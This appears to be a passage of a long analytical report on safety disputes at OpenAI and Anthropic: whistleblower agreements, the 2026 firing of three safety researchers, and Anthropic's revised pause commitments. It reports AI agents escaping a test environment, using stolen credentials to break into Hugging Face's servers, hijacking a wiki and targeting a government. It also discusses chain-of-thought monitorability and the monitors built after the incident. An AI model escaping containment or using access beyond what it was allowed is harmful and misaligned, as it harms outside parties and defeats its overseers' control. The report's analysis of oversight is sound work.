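### The complaint to the SEC and the Right to Warn letter

Anonymous whistleblowers also objected that OpenAI's contracts discouraged employees from going to the government. They filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and followed it with a letter to its chair on 1 July 2024. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm, says that the contracts blocked reports about AI safety to federal regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to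 probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that in the letter, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to examine both OpenAI's old agreements and its efforts to fix the problem.

Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether it had granted those requests. That figure would help show whether the contracts had stopped people from reporting, but OpenAI is not known to have published it. There is also no public sign that the SEC ruled on the complaint.

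By then some current and former employees had made a broader case. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024, had 13 signatories, 11 of them from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Ordinary whistleblower protection would not help, they wrote, because it mostly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for four commitments:

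1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. To give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

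The last request was the most contentious because a company cannot easily let each employee decide when to reveal a secret. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first. OpenAI had already met most of the first request twelve days before the letter appeared, so Piper's reporting deserves the credit for that change.

Critics noted that the letter came with few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had given the press only one concrete example: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Two years later Campbell gave much the same account under oath. The lack of detail in 2024 was weak evidence against the signatories, because their main complaint was that confidentiality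 agreements prevented them from giving any.

### What had changed by 2026

The exit agreements led to the clearest reform. OpenAI repeated to the senators that it would not enforce the old clauses, except for the mutual ones.

Held promised to allow more time for testing in future, and the preparedness team's representative said that the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version defined severe harm more exactly, which is useful to testers but does not give them more time. It changed the threshold from harm to "many individuals" to thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, and kept the alternative of economic damage in the hundreds of billions.

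The safety teams fared worst. OpenAI disbanded Campbell's group, which studied readiness for human-level AI, later in 2024. It hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026, but would not tell TechCrunch how it now approached the problem that Superalignment had worked on. Tech Brew reported that Altman said in The New Yorker's 2026 article that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his "vibes", though OpenAI would still run safety projects. The company also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said when announcing the grant that laboratories like its own are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. If so, outside researchers cannot make up for the resources that the Superalignment team did not get.

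OpenAI has not published how much of the promised 20 percent it has used, and it has until July 2027 to use the rest.

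## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said they had been doing their jobs, and Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

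Unlike Leike, who left OpenAI by choice, the three researchers were dismissed, possibly as punishment. Neither they nor OpenAI have published the messages, policies or findings that would show whether it was. The clearest safety objection on record came from two employees, whose warning executives rejected months before the dismissals. It is unclear whether either employee was among the three.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the outside investigation

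Part of the dispute dates to July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

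OpenAI asked METR, one of the outside evaluators that had tested GPT-4o, to investigate. Korbak became METR's technical contact inside the company, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, six days of access. Critics thought METR had too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August.

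On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. They sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Among other things, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar complained that both companies had supplied some information but less than the lawmakers had requested.

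Outsiders had some reason not to rely on OpenAI's own announcements. In another incident, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had made it public. Nolan writes that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer standards for disclosing such events. She also points out that nobody has shown that the information the three researchers allegedly shared was related to such incidents.

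### The Astra article and the search for a leak

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to find the source.

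The article touched on Korbak and Balesni's area of work. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. If an agent in a test writes, "The answers are probably on another company's server, and I have found a password that may work," a person or a monitoring program that reads this can stop the agent before it logs in. If the agent reasons in a form that nobody can read, the login is the first sign of trouble. Researchers call how well outsiders can follow a model's reasoning its monitorability.

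Korbak had been investigating why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Before they joined OpenAI, they and Wang had started a position paper on the subject with researchers from across the industry.

The three deny leaking the Astra story and say they do not know who did. They argue that they had no motive because the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies would accept. That is plausible, since companies discuss their designs less freely when they fear leaks, and competitors who hear that a technique works have a reason to copy it. But their denial and apparent lack of motive do not prove that none of them was the source.

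In September OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, Free Press Journal reports. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him.

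Greenblatt worked for one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited in over the summer, so contact with him was not suspicious in itself. But permission to investigate the Hugging Face break-in would not have covered the design of Astra. The disappearing messages are also inconclusive. Many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it removes the record an employer would need to prove a leak. It also deprives the researchers of their best defence, which would be to produce the messages and show that they contained nothing confidential.

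In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI writes that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause ended on the day the dismissals became public, but there is no evidence that the two events were connected. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to interrupt important work over a safety problem while it was investigating the three researchers.

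OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it dismissed the researchers. That week it announced that it had warned more than 100 outside organisations about misbehaving agents. One incident involved the Australian government, which OpenAI's agents had by then targeted twice. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection and competition regulator, opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

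### The reasons the researchers say they were given

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Each also posted a short account on social media. The table combines what they wrote with what reporters established about their jobs.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
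|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitorability; technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being developed |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team; co-led work on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access, and she had asked for its removal |
| Balesni | Tests of model alignment; commitments between companies on monitorability | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work and supported it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing materials |

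Korbak says OpenAI never gave him its reason in writing. The head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang gave the most detailed account. She said an executive had given her access to an email account so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so and she could not remove it herself. Her own mail and the executive's appeared in one inbox, with nothing to show which message was meant for whom. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

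OpenAI could check most of this against records. IT departments keep records of requests, and mail systems can often show which messages a user opened and when. If the records match Wang's account, it is hard to see why OpenAI would dismiss her for one accidental click that she promptly reported. The dismissal would be easier to understand if they show that she opened many messages over several weeks. OpenAI has published neither the records nor a reply to her account.

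The two men's answers leave more room for a breach. Korbak and colleagues write that Korbak "made every effort to act within OpenAI's policies as they then stood", which is weaker than saying that he never broke one. Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them, so he did send documents or extracts outside the company, and his judgement of what was sensitive may have differed from the security team's. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders, so they and OpenAI may agree on much of what was sent but disagree about whether it was confidential.

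The three also wrote about a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo. They said OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed the allegation was based on a mistake. If the allegation did play a part in their dismissal, OpenAI gave them no chance to answer it beforehand.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's public explanation has been consistent but brief. When the news broke, it said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after the letter, it wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

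The company went slightly further with Forlini, telling her it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. A pattern would be a stronger reason than any the researchers report, because each researcher describes a single complaint that sounds minor or unfair. An employer might reasonably forgive one misdirected email or one careless message to an evaluator but lose confidence in someone who broke the same rules repeatedly.

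OpenAI has good reasons to guard this kind of information. The design of a leading model is among its most valuable secrets, and a safety researcher who studies how the model reasons has to know much of that design. The company also had recent cause for alarm, since the authorities had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a meeting room used by executives. Even a leak motivated by safety can do harm. If a technique makes models more capable and harder to monitor, telling outsiders how it works could help it spread.

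OpenAI can also point out that it had invited outside scrutiny. It brought in METR, and on 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A company can want evaluators to have such access and still insist on deciding who provides it and what they may share. Otherwise any researcher with a contact at METR could decide what the company discloses.

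The weak point in this case is whether the policies were "clear". The three researchers say internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time" because nothing like it had happened before. OpenAI refers to established procedures. Both descriptions could be accurate if the rules on model designs were old and the rules on working with METR were new, but then it matters which rules each researcher broke. OpenAI could have named the policies without revealing any secrets. Employers often say little about dismissals because they fear lawsuits, which may explain why OpenAI did not name them, but outsiders cannot judge the decision without that information.

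### The response from Congress

Casar reacted before the researchers had spoken publicly. "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," he wrote, and promised to demand an explanation. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

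The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers", which fits neither side's account. A whistleblower normally reveals wrongdoing that an organisation wants to hide. OpenAI denies firing anyone for that, and the researchers don't claim to have done it. They say everything they shared was within their jobs and none of it was confidential. The label may also not help them legally, because Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that any law protected disclosures to private safety organisations.

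The lawmakers also asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said that the pause had ended four weeks before the request. Either the lawmakers' information was out of date or OpenAI had not made clear that work had resumed. The second possibility would lend some support to their complaint about transparency.

Their question about other dismissals for raising safety concerns is of limited use because OpenAI says it dismissed nobody for that reason, so by its own account it could truthfully answer "none". A better question would be how many employees it had caught breaking the same information rules since 2024, which departments they worked in, and what penalty each received.

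### The warning executives turned down

The lawmakers' letter also contains the only report of both a specific safety objection and the response to it. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin takes this account from the letter, which cites the New York Times, so it is not first-hand. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply of 31 August.

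If the account is right, the executives overruled this objection, since they heard it and gave a reason for rejecting it. The reason was poor because they explained why better monitoring would be inconvenient, but not whether the existing monitoring was good enough. IBM's managers gave much the same answer in 1974, when they told the reviewers of FS that building the software in small steps did not fit the schedule. IBM's mistake resulted in a late operating system, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

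Later events support the two employees. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. With that much warning, staff could have stopped the agents. A replay is an easier test than real use, because the company already knew what had gone wrong. The monitors' usefulness also depends on how many false alarms they raise, since staff who see hundreds of harmless runs flagged each day may overlook a dangerous one. Even so, the result suggests that the agents' behaviour gave usable warning signs well in advance.

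It is unclear whether this episode involved any of the three dismissed researchers. Given their work, Korbak and Balesni might have been the two employees, but they might also have had no connection to them. If one of the three gave the warning, the dismissals would look more like retaliation, because OpenAI would have removed someone whose prediction had embarrassed its executives.

The dismissed researchers opposed Astra's kind of design. In their letter, written after they had lost their jobs, they urged OpenAI and other developers not to go ahead with anything that further reduces monitorability while safety depends on it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), which carried the Journal's article, reports that they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. No public document shows what they asked executives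 to do about Astra, or what answer they got.

OpenAI's leaders seem to have agreed with the researchers in principle. The researchers quote Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, as saying that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Balesni says he worked on commitments between companies and discussed them with board members and top executives. If Astra's design hides more of its reasoning, OpenAI built it despite a worry that its chief scientist shared. The three may have objected to that decision internally but be unable to say so without revealing confidential details, a restriction that signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained about in 2024. So far, the documented dispute is over how they handled information.

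That dispute still matters for safety because METR can only investigate what it is shown, so a rule about who may talk to METR also limits what METR can discover. Suppose the logs of an incident fill a thousand files and an evaluator has six days. An employee who tells the evaluator which twenty to read first may help more than formal permission to read all thousand. But the same employee could also reveal something the evaluator had no right to know, and a company would have difficulty forbidding such disclosures without discouraging useful guidance.

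### Retaliation, enforcement or something in between

Three explanations would fit the public facts. Each predicts something that OpenAI could confirm or refute from its own files.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for pressing safety concerns | OpenAI was more lenient with people who broke the same rules but did not press for outside scrutiny | Penalties for comparable breaches elsewhere in the company |
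| Ordinary enforcement of confidentiality | Written rules already forbade what the three did, and OpenAI applied them to everyone | The rules, their dates and a description of what left the company |
| Selective or badly explained enforcement | The three broke a rule, but colleagues did the same without penalty, or nobody had made the rule clear | How the security team chose whose phones to check |

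The timing makes retaliation look likely at first. OpenAI dismissed three people who wanted more outside scrutiny, during a series of embarrassing incidents and shortly after a critical article about a model they had studied. Two of them say OpenAI gave their contact with outsiders as the reason. Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances".

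But safety researchers with many outside contacts would also be overrepresented among people dismissed under a fair policy. As an invented example, suppose 50 safety researchers each have 100 conversations a year with outside experts, while 2,000 other employees each have one. The researchers would have 5,000 of the 7,000 conversations, so if everyone were equally careful, they would commit about 71 percent of the breaches. The jobs of the people dismissed are therefore weak evidence of a motive.

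OpenAI's other conduct also fits badly with a plan to get rid of safety work. In November, after dismissing Wang, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, the programme she had helped to lead. A safety case is a written argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI also said that it now ran frontier training without live internet access. A company can adopt a researcher's ideas and still resent the researcher, so this does not rule out retaliation. The three researchers fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw the access Altman promised METR, so whether METR gets that access will be a better test.

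The easiest explanation to establish would be that OpenAI was simply enforcing its rules. The company could publish the relevant rules and say, in general terms, that a researcher had sent an outsider a description of a model's design on a certain date, but it has done neither. Reporters have not supplied these details either, and their accounts of the information involved differ. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the Journal wrote about model designs. Neither subject obviously matches an executive's email or how Korbak spoke to METR.

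OpenAI had already fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in April 2024. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case suggests that the company had long been strict about such sharing, which would make it harder for anyone to claim surprise in 2026. It can't show that OpenAI applied the policy evenly, because Aschenbrenner was also in contact with outside researchers.

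The leak inquiry led to three different complaints, which suggests that enforcement may have been selective. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 employees knew enough about Astra to be the source of the article, and that ten of them had at some point broken an information rule. If the security team examined only the three who talked most to safety groups, it might find a real violation by each of them, while seven colleagues who had also broken a rule kept their jobs. Each dismissal would look justified on its own, but the choice of whom to examine would have decided who was fired. OpenAI has not said how many phones it asked to see.

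On present evidence, this last explanation seems slightly more likely than the others. The researchers' own accounts describe conduct that a strict employer could call a breach, and an investigation of three people's phones would probably have found something. But OpenAI gave at least one of them no written reason, has not identified the rules, and has not answered the claim that the rules changed during the investigation. Ordinary enforcement would become more likely if evidence showed that any of the three had passed on Astra's design, and retaliation would if an internal message showed an executive complaining about their campaigning. The case could count as suppression in the sense used here only if such evidence of retaliation emerged.

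### Whether other employees will keep quiet

Even justified dismissals can discourage safety warnings, because the people who remain don't see the evidence. Korbak and colleagues write that communications about their firing have made former coworkers "afraid to speak". They argue that everyone at OpenAI has to guess what conduct is acceptable "if conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal". Wang told remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

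Their argument is strongest on the vagueness of OpenAI's explanation. If the company had said that someone sent a diagram of Astra to an unauthorised person, employees would know not to send diagrams and could keep talking to METR. OpenAI said only that three colleagues broke clear policies, so a cautious researcher may cancel the call with METR. Requests to unlock personal phones probably add to the effect, since even an employee who has done nothing wrong may not want the security team to read private messages. IBM's need-to-know rules did similar harm by keeping engineers from learning enough about FS to criticise the whole design.

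There is little evidence that people have fallen silent. It comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in the claim and published it only about a week after they left. Forlini found that people were arguing about the dismissals inside OpenAI as well as on social media, so at least some staff were still willing to disagree. Earlier, 394 employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which took its key term from Wang. There is no known report that OpenAI punished anyone for signing it, but signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being the one person who tells an outside evaluator where to look.

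The three were also able to criticise the company within days of leaving it. In early 2024, a departing employee who did that could have lost a large amount of vested equity. OpenAI has since reformed its exit agreements, which may have made the letter possible, but the reform does not protect employees who want to speak out and keep their jobs.

OpenAI could measure some of the effect by counting how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators, submitted concerns internally and resigned, and comparing the figures from before and after October. A fall in outside contacts would not be conclusive, because a stricter policy is meant to stop some of them, but a fall in internal reports would be hard to explain that way. The researchers asked for something simpler, a written statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked OpenAI to circulate their letter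 among the staff.

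## Anthropic's changed commitments on pausing, 2026

For more than two years Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it still delayed training its next model. No known document or news report shows that an employee objected to the withdrawal internally and was overruled. The best-known critic from its staff, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September over the race between AI companies and criticised OpenAI as much as Anthropic.

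### The promise of 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that took effect in September 2023. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was ASL-1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

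Each level had its own required safeguards. For example, tests during training might show that a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Before training it further, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. Anthropic could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

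Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not move a model to a lower level on the grounds that competitors' models were just as dangerous. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that did not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose one.

Outsiders disagreed about how strictly Anthropic had committed to pausing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the first version of the policy as a commitment to pause. Well before the rewrite, a contributor to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argued that the policy did not strictly require pausing and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

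The wording favours GovAI, but the critic had a point about how the policy would work in practice, because Anthropic could change the conditions. In 2023 it promised to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these changes and explains that few employees could carry out such a theft and that they did not much affect the risk. The changes may have been sensible, but they left Anthropic to decide when it would have to stop.

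In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What the February 2026 version removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the demanding safety conditions in the second group, which it said it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It kept a duty to delay only in certain situations, which mostly depend on competitors. Two of these situations involve what the policy calls a highly capable model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

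| Situation | Under the 2023 policy | Under the February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready and less careful competitors are pressing ahead | Pause | No duty to pause; Anthropic must explain its decision in a public report |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
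| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Pause until the required safeguards are in place | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No special rule | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first row describes the situation Anthropic considered likely, in which a duty to explain replaced the duty to stop. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including its reasons for thinking that the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous too, its board and an outside trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. Some of these duties are new, and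 they could make a bad decision embarrassing, but none of them would prevent it.

In April Anthropic clarified, according to its log of changes, that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. Any company has that freedom, but the 2023 promise was valuable because it gave employees and outsiders something to hold Anthropic to when it would rather have continued.

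### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels.

Biology is an example of the first problem. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

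AI research raised a similar difficulty. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. That uncertainty makes the threshold a poor trigger for an expensive decision. The admission also suggests that the old rules were close to requiring more of Anthropic, and the company wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

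The third reason is stronger. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considered it "currently not possible" to meet. A company that promised to pause until it met such a standard could have had to pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

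All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe (invented figures), for a total of 10 percent. Any one of them can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total to 8 percent. If its safety research helps the other four, stopping might even make things worse. But all five can use this argument, and if they all do, the risk stays at 10 percent. The 2023 footnote was meant to keep Anthropic from reasoning this way.

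Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". But in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its word. That is too strong if it means Anthropic trained a model its own rules forbade, because nobody has shown that it did. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of how reliable the promise to pause was, since Anthropic withdrew it partly because of the commercial pressure it was meant to withstand.

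Some politicians suspected that pressure from the US Department of Defense had influenced the change. The department was then pressing Anthropic to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Two days after the rewrite, a statement from Democratic Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), linked the weaker safety commitments to that pressure. The evidence for a link is thin. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use existing models, whereas the pause promise concerned when Anthropic could build new ones.

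### Whether staff objected

Anthropic did not say in its announcement what its employees thought of the change. No internal memo, petition or leaked message opposing it is known, so it is unclear whether managers answered objections, ignored them or never received any.

Anthropic has an internal channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but an employee who opposed the rewrite would have had no breach to report. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. An objector would probably have had to persuade one of those people in internal discussions, which rarely become public.

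In February Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. In July it reduced this to at least 200 employees. That is still far more people than could see IBM's whole FS design, and Anthropic has good reason to fear leaks. But most of its staff may now have to judge the company's risks from an edited version, without some of the information they would need to object.

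Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February, shortly before the rewrite. His resignation may not have been a protest against it, though it looks like one at first. In a published farewell letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

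In that passage Sharma criticizes the company, and he may have known that a new policy was coming. But he did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or pausing in the letter, or name any decision he had opposed. The letter is evidence that one senior researcher felt a conflict between Anthropic's values and its conduct, but not that he opposed the February change and was overruled.

### Coxon's resignation and testimony

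Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and had worked for three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

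Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision by themselves. These arguments are close to a direct answer to Anthropic's case for the February rewrite, although the published accounts of his resignation do not mention the policy.

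Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote on X, "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, a personal estimate that no experiment can confirm. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Managers rarely agree in public with someone who has just resigned in protest, and there is no known report that Anthropic punished Hubinger for doing so.

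In October CBS News carried a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated a warning about AI while testifying. This was almost certainly Coxon, who had testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. Council speaker Julie Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward and had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The hearing lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, as BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* records.

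Coxon told the Council that AI companies moved fast, broke things and fixed them later, which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and said this could end in human extinction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture at their companies.

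"Whistleblower" is a loose description of Coxon. In the published accounts, he described a danger that Anthropic's own leaders discussed openly, and he did not reveal a hidden incident or a broken rule. His testimony is useful as the judgement of someone who helped build these models. It would be better evidence about Anthropic's decisions if he had described a particular warning, the manager who received it and the reply. No public account shows him raising his concerns with Anthropic's leaders before he left, so his case does not fit the categories of overruled, ignored or suppressed objections.

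Anthropic is not known to have answered his testimony point by point. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appeared at the same hearing. As a group, they told the Council that their companies were intensely focused on safety and that AI was already improving people's lives. Some were open to the Council's proposals. These statements do not address the claim that competition makes careful work impossible.

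Amodei had come much closer to answering it in September. Within days of the resignation, he published a blog post calling for a slowdown. He warned that AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. "We need to slow down," he told CBS News in an interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, said they agreed development had to slow. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier than slowing down first, so employees could learn little from the agreement about what Anthropic would do by itself.

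### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic acted on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had improved its filters against misuse.

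As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each of its new frontier models for its own capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. A new model can help write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, so a hidden fault in one could affect the next. The wait would give staff some time to find such a fault first. If Anthropic finished a new model every three months (a hypothetical interval), the wait would take up about 15 percent of each cycle. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

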